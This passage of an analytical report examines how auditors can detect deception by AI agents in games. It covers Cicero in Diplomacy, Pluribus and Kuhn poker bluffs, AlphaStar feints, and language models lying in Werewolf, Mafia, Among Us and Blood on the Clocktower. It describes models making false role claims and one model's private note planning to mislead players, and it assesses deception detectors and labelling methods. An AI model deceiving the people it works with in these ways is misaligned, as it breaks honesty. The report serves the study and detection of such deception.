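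The two kinds of label still wouldn't match perfectly, because a person can mark a false excuse or a false declaration of friendship as a lie, while Cicero's plans contain only moves. The fairest comparison would use only messages about the current turn's moves, which are also the messages on which CTRL-D works best.

### Judging Cicero by Cicero's own values

CTRL-D has a further problem when the sender is Cicero, because the auditor would be judging Cicero's offers by Cicero's own estimates of their worth. CTRL-D takes its values from Cicero's value function and the recipient's alternative move from Cicero's policy, the part of the software that chooses likely moves.

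An auditor who wants to know whether Cicero had a motive to deceive should look at the gain Cicero estimated, even if the estimate was wrong. But a detector that relies on Cicero's value function would repeat its errors. If the value function underestimated how much an attack would hurt France, Switch would be too small, and CTRL-D might fail to flag an offer that a good human player would recognise as a trap.

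Edge would also be hard to interpret. Cicero's planner and filters favoured messages that benefited Cicero, so even its honest offers should look profitable. People choose their offers less systematically, so a network trained on human messages could wrongly classify Cicero's honest offers as lies.

The opposite error is possible too. To calculate Switch, the auditor needs a move that Cicero might make instead of the promised one. The natural choice is the move that Cicero was planning at the time. But Cicero usually wrote messages that matched its plan, so aⱼ would be the same as âⱼ. Switch would then be zero, because

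*u*ᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) = 0.

Edge would measure only how much Cicero gained from honest cooperation. It would show no danger to the recipient even if Cicero changed its plan a minute later and attacked. Using the most profitable betrayal as the alternative avoids this problem, but then almost any offer between neighbours could look dangerous.

An auditor can reduce the circularity by repeating the calculation with a value function from a different Diplomacy program, preferably one that other people trained on other games. Messages that look suspicious under both value functions are better candidates for close reading. The auditor can also check the final orders, which don't depend on either program's estimates but show only what the agent did.

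When the players are general-purpose language models, this circularity disappears because Cicero's value function is independent of them. However, Cicero may play too well for its value estimates to be a fair guide to the models' motives. A large Edge would show that a strong player could have profited from betrayal, but a model that struggles to write legal orders, as some did in the games run by Duffy and colleagues, may never have noticed the opportunity.

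## Bluffs and feints in records of moves alone

In poker, a bet suggests a strong hand, so a player with a weak one can bet and hope the others fold. An auditor has no statements to check, but a record that includes everyone's cards shows what the player held when betting. A later change of plan therefore can't explain the bet, whereas it might explain a broken promise in Diplomacy.

### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

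Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means declining to bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and loses the hand. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

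Suppose the first player checks with the queen and the second player bets. The second player may have the king, or may be bluffing with the jack, which can win only if the first player folds. Let *p* be the probability of a bluff. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, while folding loses one. The two choices are equally good when

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −1, which gives *p* = 1/4.

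If more than 1/4 of the second player's bets were bluffs, the first player should always call with the queen, and bluffing would lose money. If fewer were bluffs, the first player should always fold the queen, and extra bluffs would make money. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the share of bets that are bluffs, *p*, is therefore exactly 1/4. The second player always bets the king, so if they bet the jack with probability *x*, then *x* / (1 + *x*) = 1/4 and *x* = 1/3.

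*AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives the same figure in its list of the game's equilibrium strategies. The first player has many equilibrium strategies, but the second player has only one. If the first player always checks, a quarter of the second player's bets are bluffs. If the first player bets as often as equilibrium allows, the share falls to a sixth, because the first player then checks fewer kings, so the second player more often holds the king when betting. An auditor who expected a quarter in every case would wrongly conclude that this second player bluffed too rarely.

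The expected share of bluffs also depends on the size of the bet, so an auditor should compare bets of similar size. For a final bet of *b* chips into a pot of *P*, the same reasoning gives a share of *b* / (*P* + 2*b*), which is one third when the bet is as large as the pot.

### What a fold hides

In ordinary poker, players show their cards only at a showdown, when nobody has folded to the last bet. The table shows the second player's bets in 540 hands of Kuhn poker. Each deal comes up equally often, both players use equilibrium strategies, and the first player always checks.

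| Second player's card | Bets | Called, cards shown | First player folded, cards hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 180 | 30 | 150 |
| Jack (bluff) | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 70 | 170 |

An auditor with all the cards logged finds 60 bluffs in 240 bets, or 25%, while an auditor with only the showdowns finds 40 bluffs in 70 bets, or 57%. All 40 of those bluffs failed, and the 20 that succeeded are missing from the showdown record, so the player looks like a reckless bluffer who never gets away with it.

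By contrast, the share of jacks that the second player bets looks too low when calculated from showdowns alone. The player also checked the jack 120 times, and all those hands went to a showdown. The showdowns therefore include 160 jacks, 40 of them bet, which suggests that the player bluffs with a quarter of jacks when the true figure is a third. *Bayesian Poker* (2013), which describes a program that learned its opponents' habits only from showdowns, warns of a likely selection bias but doesn't determine what kind.

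In Kuhn poker, an auditor can correct for this. The second player should receive about 180 jacks in 540 hands. Only 160 appear at showdowns, so about 20 of the folded hands must be jacks, but the auditor can't tell which ones.

This is much harder in full-sized poker. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) handles a fold by adding up the probabilities of every hand the player could have held, which requires a model of how the player bets each one. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that a popular way of building such models can settle on the wrong strategy even with unlimited data, because it includes only a small sample of possible strategies. In one example, an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but the method eventually assigns nearly all probability to a strategy that plays rock only 20% of the time. Ganzfried's algorithm avoids this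 if the observations are informative enough and the opponent's strategy never changes.

The missing hands, those that ended before a showdown, are probably the majority in most human poker records. Mind Matters (2020) quotes the writer Maria Konnikova on a study by the economist Ingo Fiedler, who analysed hundreds of thousands of online hands and found that fewer than a third reached a showdown.

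### Which bets count as bluffs

Even with every card visible, an auditor needs a rule for identifying bluffs. *Skill Issue* (2026), which tests language models at Kuhn poker in several languages, counts any bet with the jack as a bluff. By that rule, the model Gemma almost never bluffed. But it bet the queen from 41.6% of the time in Malay to 63.3% in Hebrew, and at equilibrium neither player ever bets the queen. Those bets are probably poor play rather than bluffs, because a player holding the king, the only better hand, has no reason to fold.

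Some jack bets may be mistakes rather than bluffs. Gemma occasionally folded the king, which can't lose. An auditor can use the rate of such blunders as a rough guide to how many apparent bluffs might be errors.

Games with more cards need more complicated rules for identifying bluffs. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compares two such rules on 100,000 games between two programs. In the paper's version of Leduc hold'em, each player has one private card, and the dealer turns up one shared card between two rounds of betting. The simpler rule counts a raise as a bluff if the player has no pair and a card below ten. The other requires the hand to be weaker than an observer would expect after the raise, and the raise to have a higher expected value than checking or calling.

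The second rule found fewer bluffs, but under both rules CFR, a program based on game theory, attempted more of them than DQN, which learned from its winnings. The comparison between the programs therefore looks more reliable than either count.

Taken literally, the second rule would not count the equilibrium bluff in Kuhn poker. A second player holding the jack loses one chip by checking. Betting loses two chips against the king and breaks even on average against the queen, so it also loses one chip on average. The bet is no better than the check, so it fails the rule's second condition. In practice, Začiragić and colleagues estimated the observer's beliefs from the logged hands and used payoffs in place of expected values. If those were the payoffs of individual hands, a bluff could fail the test just because an opponent called it.

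### The hands Pluribus played

Pluribus is a poker agent that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five people at a time from a pool of 13.

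Brown and Sandholm released the hands as a data file. In *Recording and Describing Poker Hands*, Kim (2023) notes that the file puts each hand on one dense line without identifying who took each action, and offers a more readable version. *Standalone parser for the hands that pluribus played*, a program on GitHub, prints one of the original lines, which includes the private cards of all six players, even those who folded, so successful bluffs stay in the record.

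That line, for hand 42, shows why this matters. A human player called MrBlue had a pair of tens, and another called MrOrange had a pair of aces. With an ace, king, queen and nine on the table, MrBlue bet 2,350 chips into a pot of 1,550. MrOrange folded the better hand. Someone who had only the showdown cards would never learn that MrBlue was behind. It wasn't a pure bluff, because a jack on the last card would have given MrBlue a straight. (Pluribus had already folded a five and a three.)

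*AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, says that Pluribus successfully bluffed people into folding. The claim is plausible, and Carnegie Mellon University illustrated its announcement with a video of one "massive bluff" that won. But neither source says how often Pluribus bluffed, and Brown and Sandholm don't either. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, analysed the released hands but looked only at whether players folded or stayed in during the first betting round. They also found signs that the file mislabels some of the human players, which could distort any study of how a particular person responded to Pluribus.

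An auditor could count the bluffs from the file. According to Haaf and colleagues' figures, Pluribus folded about 74% of the time in the first round, which leaves some 2,600 hands to examine. The fairer test compares Pluribus's cards with the hands an opponent would have expected it to hold. Comparing them with the cards its opponents actually held would be a mistake, because a player who bets three kings against an opponent's hidden straight has the worse hand but isn't bluffing.

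As it played, Pluribus estimated how likely an outside observer would think it was that each player, including Pluribus itself, held each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It worked out how it would act with every possible hand, balanced those actions so that its bets wouldn't give its cards away, and then chose at random according to the resulting probabilities. The released log records the action it took but not those probabilities, so a bluff that Pluribus would make 5% of the time looks the same as one it would make 95% of the time. Outsiders can't simply rerun the program either, because Brown and Sandholm published only pseudocode. They withheld the code because people play poker for money.

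### AlphaStar's reported feints

In StarCraft II, a video game in which two armies fight in real time, players see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Park and colleagues say game data show that DeepMind's agent AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces somewhere as a distraction with no intention of attacking there. But their source is a 2019 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, and they don't identify a game in which this happened.

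Park and colleagues say that the ability to feint helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active players, but they don't specify which version of AlphaStar they mean. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* explains that a preliminary version had played two top professionals in January and that a later one reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league. The 99.8% figure comes from the later version's ranking, so a feint in the January matches wouldn't support the claim.

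A StarCraft replay records both players' commands, so an auditor can reconstruct what each player could see. It doesn't record why AlphaStar sent a force somewhere. The move might have been a feint, or a real attack that AlphaStar abandoned, much as Cicero changed its plans in Diplomacy. It might also have been a threat that AlphaStar would have turned into an attack if the opponent hadn't defended.

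| Evidence in the replay | Feint | Abandoned attack | Conditional threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent could see the force | Necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Attack elsewhere | Under way before the force turns back | Begins afterwards, if at all | Not necessary |
| Why the force turns back | The opponent has moved defenders, or the other attack has begun | The attack has become less promising | The opponent has defended the target |

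One replay will rarely be enough to tell whether an abandoned attack was a feint, since an agent may attack in two places and give up on one, but many replays could be. If AlphaStar used feints, it should have sent the decoy forces more often along routes where the opponent would notice them, then attacked the places the defenders had left. It should also have sometimes turned the decoy forces back when the way was open.

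Even that pattern wouldn't show that AlphaStar had discovered the trick itself. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, its training used human games as well as games between agents. It could have copied a manoeuvre from those human games and kept it because it helped win, without representing what the opponent would believe.

### Is an expected bluff deceptive?

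Many poker players would say that bluffing is part of the game. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Brown explains that Pluribus aims to be unpredictable because, if it bet only good hands, opponents would fold whenever it bet. The article adds that the AI doesn't see bluffing as a lie. This is true but uninformative, since nothing in Pluribus's design gives it any view of lying.

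A better argument is that the opponent has no false belief to exploit. In Kuhn poker, a first player who knows the equilibrium and faces a bet while holding the queen will think there is a one-in-four chance that the bettor has the jack. Over many hands, the bettor has it a quarter of the time. This player's estimate is correct, so on most definitions there is no deception.

The usual reply is that the opponent is playing one hand, and in that hand the bluff misleads. Before the bet, the first player thought the jack and the king equally likely. After a bluff, the first player thinks the jack only 25% likely, although the card is a jack, and folds the winning card two times in three. If the second player had checked, the first player would have known the card was the jack, because the second player always bets the king. The bluff is therefore deceptive according to philosophers who count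 preventing a true belief as deception.

The reply seems right about the single hand, but it doesn't make an equilibrium bluffer systematically deceptive in Park and colleagues' sense, because bets with the king push the estimate towards the truth and the odds are right overall. This defence depends on opponents knowing how often to expect a bluff, though, and the professionals who faced Pluribus had to work that out as they played. One of them, Chris Ferguson, told Facebook (2019) that it was "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand". Nobody knows whether Pluribus bluffed at equilibrium frequency either, because its method guarantees an equilibrium only in two-player games.

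An auditor can look for signs that opponents misjudged how often the agent bluffs. In the Kuhn example, the first player should fold the queen to two-thirds of bets. Someone who folds much more often either underestimates the bluffing or is too cautious. Pluribus couldn't take advantage of such a player because its strategy didn't adapt to its opponents, but *AlphaExploitem* trains an agent to do so. If an agent learns to bluff more against people who fold too readily, it profits from their mistake about how often it bluffs, and the equilibrium defence no longer applies.

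The defence also fits language models poorly. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play 27 games with known equilibria. The strongest broke even against equilibrium play, but none randomised as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of the decision points tested. In Kuhn poker, if the second player bet every jack, half the bets faced by an opponent holding a queen would be bluffs. An opponent who expected a quarter would be wrong about the strategy as well as the card. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that a model can give a plausible reason for its play in one hand and still choose actions with the wrong frequencies across all its hands. To find that error, an auditor has to count the model's actions across hands.

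## Hidden-role games played by language models

Logs of Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us usually include the players' secret roles, so they can show when a player made a false claim about their role, much as a poker record with every card visible shows when a player bet on a weak hand. A program can therefore check such claims in thousands of games with almost no effort.

Some researchers simplify further by counting everything a werewolf says as a lie. This avoids labelling individual messages, but it counts the werewolves' true statements as lies and misses anything misleading that the villagers say.

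### What a program can look up

In most versions of Werewolf, a few players with special roles help the villagers. The Seer learns one player's role each night, and the Doctor protects one player from the werewolves. The log stores these night actions along with the roles, votes and deaths, so a program can check claims about any of them.

*The Perfect Bluff* (Yui, 2026) describes a game that shows how far such checks can go. Yui is an AI agent, run by Mingxuan He, that publishes its analyses on a blog. In the game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played a werewolf named Taylor. Facing three suspicious opponents, Taylor claimed to be the Doctor and gave a full history of its protections. It said that it had saved Jordan on the first night and Casey on the second, that Casey then died because the rules barred it from protecting the same player two nights in a row, and that it had saved Quinn on the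 fourth night.

Most of this was true. Jordan, Casey and Quinn did survive those nights, Casey did die on the third, and the rule exists. But Taylor was not the one who saved them. The real Doctor, played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, objected, but Quinn found Taylor's version more consistent, and the werewolves eventually won. The villagers could not check Taylor's claim, but a program with the log could check it using only the list of roles.

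Other statements are harder to check. Suppose Dana is a villager who voted for Lee yesterday.

| Statement | Said by a werewolf | Said by an ordinary villager |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a villager" | False, and the speaker knows it | True |
| "Dana is a werewolf" | False, and the speaker knows it | False, but probably an honest mistake |
| "Dana voted for Lee yesterday" | True | True |
| "I have a bad feeling about Dana" | Almost certainly insincere, but there is no fact to check | Possibly sincere |

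### Why the role is a poor label for a message

Even a true statement can give a werewolf away. Foaster, which runs a Werewolf benchmark, reports a game in which nobody died on the first night. The next day a werewolf named Hugo, played by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, wondered aloud why the werewolves had chosen Alice. They had chosen Alice, but only the werewolves and the Witch, who can save a victim, knew that. An auditor who labels messages by the speaker's role would record Hugo's true remark as a lie.

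Villagers mislead each other too. In Taylor's game, the Seer learned on the first night that Taylor was a werewolf. It hid this so that the werewolves wouldn't kill it, and based its accusation on Taylor's behaviour instead. The others found the case weak and voted the Seer out. If messages are labelled by role, all of the Seer's messages count as honest, although it was hiding the real reason for its accusation.

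In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests detectors that read a model's internal activations, a language-model judge checked each public statement for falsehoods, regardless of the speaker's role. It found none in 1,457 of the dataset's werewolf statements and at least one in another 1,592. These figures don't show how often werewolves lie, because the dataset contains equal numbers of each combination of role and truthfulness. All the townspeople's false statements come from replayed turns in which the researchers told the model to assert a particular falsehood, perhaps because natural examples were scarce.

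*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had each model privately record, after every statement it made, whether the statement was deceptive. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), and villagers labelled 107 of their 150 (71%). The types of deception they could choose included omission, so a villager that kept a suspicion to itself could count its own message as deceptive. By this measure, a speaker's role barely helps predict whether a message is deceptive.

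The totals in *WOLF* are inconsistent, however. The paper gives the number of analysed statements as both 324 and 7,320. At its average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would cover only ten games, but it reports running 100. It also reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, which is less than half the rate in its table. The percentages are therefore not reliable, though the self-labels are still useful as a warning about definitions.

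### Are models harder to catch than people?

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, researchers ran 35 games of Mafia between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with two mafia members and eight bystanders in each game. Agents could speak whenever they chose during each two-and-a-half-minute day. The researchers compared these games with 28 human games from the collection by Ibraheem and colleagues, leaving out 16 others in which players had technical problems or didn't vote.

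Another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the public part of each game without role information and guessed who the two mafia members were. The researchers define everything the mafia says as a lie, so they treat a wrong guess as a sign of good lying. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo correctly named at least one mafia member, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
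|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector also named both mafia members less often in the models' games than in people's (8% against 13%). The researchers conclude that the models deceive better than people do.

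The six-point gap is within the margin of error, which would be about 14 points even if all 198 transcripts were independent. They aren't, since the same game appears up to four times. Random guessing also does slightly better in the human games, which had fewer players on average. The detector beat chance by 14.5 points in the models' games and 18.3 points in the human ones, a difference of 3.8 points.

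The models' games also contained far more text. They averaged 269 utterances with a mean length of 110 words, compared with 73 utterances with a mean length of six words in the human games. That comes to about 29,500 words per game for the models and 430 for people, nearly 70 times as many. The researchers argue that long transcripts can't have overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it saw more days. But later days add votes and eliminations as well as words, and this extra information could have helped the detector enough to hide any harm from the length. A fairer test would limit the agents to messages of about six words.

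A more basic problem is that the detector measures how well the mafia blends in. All ten players in the models' games were copies of GPT-4o, so the mafia and the bystanders shared a writing style. A mafia agent that wrote as blandly as the eight bystanders would be hard to pick out even if it never said anything false.

### Lying or evading?

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examines what kinds of deception models use. Copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024, played 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. The hostile players are called impostors, and the others, the crewmates, can also win by finishing a set of tasks. The games covered 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with 100 games for each combination and four to eight players per game. The agents produced 34,882 usable utterances in meetings, which Google's Gemini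 sorted into categories.

Of the deceptive utterances, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2% were falsification, 0.7% were concealment, and the rest were missing or impossible to classify. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be evasive. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not compare it with a version without safety training.

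A simpler explanation is that the agents made few factual claims, which left little room for outright lies. Gemini also sorted the utterances by speech act, such as asserting, promising or requesting. About 98% were directives, such as a suggestion that everyone check a certain room, and a suggestion can't be false. Factual claims made up 1.7% of the impostors' utterances and 0.5% of the crewmates'. It would be more informative to know what share of the impostors' factual claims were false.

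Whether a statement is evasive or a lie also depends on facts that aren't in the sentence. The paper's example of equivocation is a player who says they were near Storage but "didn't really see what happened". That is a lie if the speaker was the killer, so a labeller would have to look up the player's actions. The paper also has no category for honest statements, so it isn't clear how to label a crewmate's sincere "I'm not sure".

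Milkowski and Weninger found more equivocation in games with more ejections (a rank correlation of 0.57) and attribute this to social pressure. But an ejection requires a meeting, in which the survivors speak over three rounds, so games with more ejections tend to contain more talk of every kind. The rate of equivocation per utterance would be a better test. None of the types of deception reliably predicted which side won.

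### Do werewolves sound different?

The largest analysis of these games is a blog post, *When AI Deceives, It Looks Nothing Like Human Deception* (Yui and He, 2026), which covers 882,510 messages from 31,479 Werewolf games between eight models. The Werewolf games come from Game Arena, which Google DeepMind launched with Kaggle, Google's data-science platform. Kelly (2026) announced them in February in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* and named deception research as one of their purposes. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) later described the platform in a technical report, *Game Arena*, and released full game records. They rated the models on 31,472 games, seven fewer than in the blog post.

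An auditor can trace the games, but the analysis is harder to check. Yui designed and carried it out, and the code is available only on request. Repeating it independently would mean rebuilding the word lists and the software that reads the logs. Until someone does that, the post's figures are best treated as leads to follow up.

Yui and He write "when lying" where they mean "when playing a werewolf". They report that all eight models wrote longer messages as werewolves, and that seven used more hedging words such as "maybe". All eight also used more first-person words such as "I" and "my", by 0.55% to 1.02%. Studies of people have found that liars use fewer, so Yui and He conclude that AI deception reverses the human pattern and that detectors built for people will fail.

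That conclusion requires a comparison with human players, and the dataset has none. The earlier studies put people in quite different situations. A werewolf often has to answer accusations, which is hard to do without saying "I", so a person in that role might use the word just as much.

The post also claims that the best deceivers show the fewest signs of deception. Models whose hedging increased more when they played werewolves tended to win less often (a rank correlation of −0.64). With only eight models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so this one is not. The post says that Gemini 3 Pro, the most successful werewolf, had the smallest increase in hedging, but in the post's own table GPT-5.2 did. Gemini 3 Pro also had the largest increase in first-person words, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it sounded the way it does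 when honest.

Yui and He call coordination between werewolves the strongest predictor of success, partly because pairs of Gemini 3 Pro won 52.1% of their games while mixed pairs averaged 31.7%. But Gemini 3 Pro was also the strongest werewolf, so two of them would probably win more often even without coordinating especially well.

Cui and colleagues chose their comparison groups more carefully. They took 5,404 public utterances from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, with 12 players per game and 12 models in all. They excluded players with special roles, whose duties affect what they talk about. They then compared 1,394 utterances by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, adjusting for model and message length. The figures in the table are extra dictionary matches per 100 words.

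| Type of word in werewolves' messages | Yui and He | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | More, in seven of eight models | More (+0.059) |
| Certainty | Fewer, in all eight models | More (+0.074) |
| First person | More, in all eight models | More (+0.036) |

The two analyses disagree about whether werewolves express more or less certainty than villagers. Yui and He count "confirmed" as a certainty word, and both "confirmed" and "inspected" were typical of the villagers' side. Seers talk this way, so the werewolves' apparent lack of certainty may partly reflect the Seer's reports. However, Cui and colleagues found more certainty among wolves whether or not they included the special roles, so the disagreement could also come from the language or the word lists. All of these effects are small. A difference of 0.074 is about one extra match in 1,350 words.

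A result based on word counts can depend on a single word. In the Chinese games, wolves scored higher on emotional intensity, which was the clearest difference of all by one measure, but almost entirely because of the word *tai* ("too"). One wolf used it in an argument rather than an outburst, calling two matching inspection reports too much of a coincidence. When the researchers removed the word from the dictionary, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002.

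Three people also rated 392 of the utterances on scales from 0 to 3, without knowing the speakers' roles. They gave wolves higher scores for explaining themselves too much (by 0.42), for presenting themselves as trustworthy (0.32), for talking about themselves (0.26) and for emotional emphasis (0.19). They saw no clear difference in unjustified confidence, even though wolves used more certainty words.

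Compared with the word counts, these ratings are better evidence that wolves talk differently. But they don't show that lying causes the difference, since Cui and colleagues did not check whether any utterance was true. Wolves also know who their teammates are and have a different goal, and either could affect how they talk.

### Three ways to label a message

The most direct method compares claims with the state of the game. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) gives detailed rules for doing this with recorded Werewolf games. Under these rules, whether a statement is truthful depends on what the speaker knew. A Seer who saw that a player was a villager can truthfully repeat it even if the role has since changed without the Seer's knowledge. Questions, jokes and guesses count as neutral.

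This works well for claims about roles and votes, but it classes some deceptive statements by werewolves as neutral. A villager who says "I feel like Laura is suspicious" is guessing, while a werewolf who says it is only pretending to guess, because werewolves already know whether Laura is one of them.

Labelling speech acts can fill part of this gap. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 to separate messages that express suspicion of a player from messages that directly state the player is a werewolf. Speech acts alone don't reveal deception, as the Among Us games show, but an auditor could combine these labels with the list of roles. A werewolf who directly accuses a villager is knowingly saying something false. A werewolf who only expresses suspicion of a villager is probably feigning doubt, and the auditor should count those cases separately.

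The third method is to ask a language model which side a speaker is on. Cui and colleagues gave five models 480 utterances, half from werewolves and half from villagers, with a few labelled examples. The models identified the speaker's side correctly between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy is less useful in a real game, where werewolves are a minority. Suppose a quarter of the messages come from werewolves and a judge is right 70% of the time about each side. Only 44% of the messages it attributes to werewolves would come from them, and many of those messages would be true.

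Agarwal and colleagues used the other players as judges and report a precision of 72%, only slightly above the base rate. Speakers had marked 69.4% of the statements as deceptive, so a player who suspected every statement would have had a precision of 69.4%.

Some of the studies checked their labels against people's.

| What a language model labelled | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people | Stability of the model's labels |
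|---|---|---|---|
| Speech acts in Among Us (Gemini) | 72% | 72% | Same label in three runs for 40.9% of utterances |
| Types of deception in Among Us (Gemini) | 73% | 86% | Same label in three runs for 87.2% of utterances |
| Behaviour in Chinese Werewolf, rated 0 to 3 | Krippendorff's α of 0.87 to 0.96 | Rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.92 | Average change of 0.18 points when the prompt was reworded |

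(Krippendorff's α measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

The figures for Among Us are less reliable than they appear. Milkowski and Weninger checked each set of labels against human labels on only 50 utterances. They also describe the variation in speech-act labels across three runs as minor, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 98% of utterances were directives. If all three runs had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, at least 94% would have received the same label every time. Only 40.9% did, so at least one run must have produced a very different mix of labels.

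The deception labels were more stable, but Gemini may have overstated how much of the deception was equivocation. It chose that label 91% of the time. Two people who each did the same would have to agree on at least 82% of the utterances. The human coders agreed on 73%, so at least one of them probably used the label less often than Gemini did.

In the Chinese games, the model's ratings follow people's quite closely. That supports using a model to rate thousands of messages for traits such as overexplaining. It doesn't show that those traits are evidence of lying, because neither the model nor the people rated truthfulness.

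To check claims about roles, night actions and votes, an auditor should use a language model only to extract the claims from messages, and an ordinary program to compare them with the game state. For example, the model can extract "Taylor claims to be the Doctor", and the program can then look up Taylor's role. A person can check a sample of extracted claims much more easily than verdicts such as "deceptive".

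### Instructions and familiar styles

The models' instructions can produce some of the behaviour that researchers then measure. In *WOLF*, the prompts require werewolves to hide their identities and mislead others, so their deception was instructed. The Game Arena prompt is milder and tells models to put their team's victory ahead of their own survival. Taylor voted against its own partner when the village was about to expel the partner anyway. Yui calls this vote cold and calculated, but a model might also vote this way because it was following the prompt.

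To measure the effect of the prompt directly, Cui and colleagues took 200 moments when a villager was about to speak and had six models write the next message. The public conversation stayed the same, but the models were told either that the speaker was an ordinary villager or that it was a wolf who should talk like a villager. The wolf prompt raised the certainty score by 0.164, more than twice the difference between wolves and villagers in the real games. These models had no earlier lies to keep up, so changing the prompt was enough to alter how they wrote. The experiment changed the identity and the speaking instruction together, so it can't separate their effects.

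The software that runs the games can also cause a model to make false statements. When a Game Arena log grows too long for a model, the software drops the oldest quarter of it and repeats this until the log fits. A model that contradicts itself late in a long game may no longer have its earlier statements in its input. An auditor should check what the input contained before calling the contradiction a lie.

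Models may also favour other models from their own company. Murphy analysed votes in Agent Island, not deception, so the study gives no rate of lying to compare with the others. Players had anonymous names, yet models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than models from other companies were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, while for Anthropic's it was 3.7, which could have been chance. The models may have recognised a familiar style, or they may have found the same kinds of argument convincing. In a hidden-role game, either tendency could help a werewolf survive when the voters include models from its own company.

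The same bias could affect a judge. In the Mafia study, one OpenAI model looked for the mafia among copies of another, and nobody knows whether the similarity between the models helped or hurt. Simpler classifiers can also depend on style. Cui and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise wolves from a single model's messages. Their accuracy was 52.7% on other models' messages, compared with 95.9% on the messages they were trained on, a figure that overstates their ability. An auditor should therefore test a detector on models it has never seen, and use judges from several companies to check whether the verdicts depend on who made the judge.

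## Agents' recorded private reasoning as evidence of intent

Some game logs include text that a language model wrote before it spoke and that the other players couldn't see. This text records what the player was planning at the time, which public messages and moves never do. An auditor may be able to use it to distinguish a lie from a change of plan or a slip.

Cicero's intents were only sets of moves, so even a complete log of them couldn't include a reason for sending a message. A language model can write in ordinary sentences which player it is trying to mislead and why, but it is harder to tell whether those sentences describe what actually produced its next message.

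### A private note in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower resembles Werewolf, with an evil team of a Demon and its minions. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Every player has a special role, and some roles make executions risky. If the players execute the Saint, who is on the good team, the evil team wins immediately.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranked models using 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was evil and the older Claude Opus 4.6 was good. Harper, the Saint, had egged the village on, and it had correctly cornered Jules, the Demon. But one of the minions had a secret power to become the new Demon if Jules died, which would keep the game going.

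| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Private note | The minion wrote that if the village executed Jules, "I'd become the Imp" (the Demon) and "town wouldn't have any way to know" |
| Public statement | "Kill him! He's the Demon!" The minion added that if the game didn't end, the village should execute Harper next |
| Outcome | Harper called this a "fair deal", and Jules used its last words to tell the village to remember that Harper had lied |

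The accusation was true, so a program that compared claims with the list of roles would mark it as honest. The deception was in the second half, where the minion told the village that if the game continued, Harper's claim to be the Saint would look false. According to its note, the minion expected to take over as Demon, which would keep the game going whether or not Harper was honest. It therefore had good reason to think the test it proposed would give the wrong answer, and if the village then executed Harper, evil would win.

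The list of roles would show that the minion had this power, but not whether the model was considering that power when it spoke. A minion might turn on a doomed teammate just to look innocent. The note suggests that this explanation is incomplete, and Harper's reply is unusually direct evidence that a listener accepted the false part. If the note accurately records the reasoning behind what the model said, this was intentional deception. This example doesn't show how often such schemes occur, since Patel picked the game because he enjoyed it.

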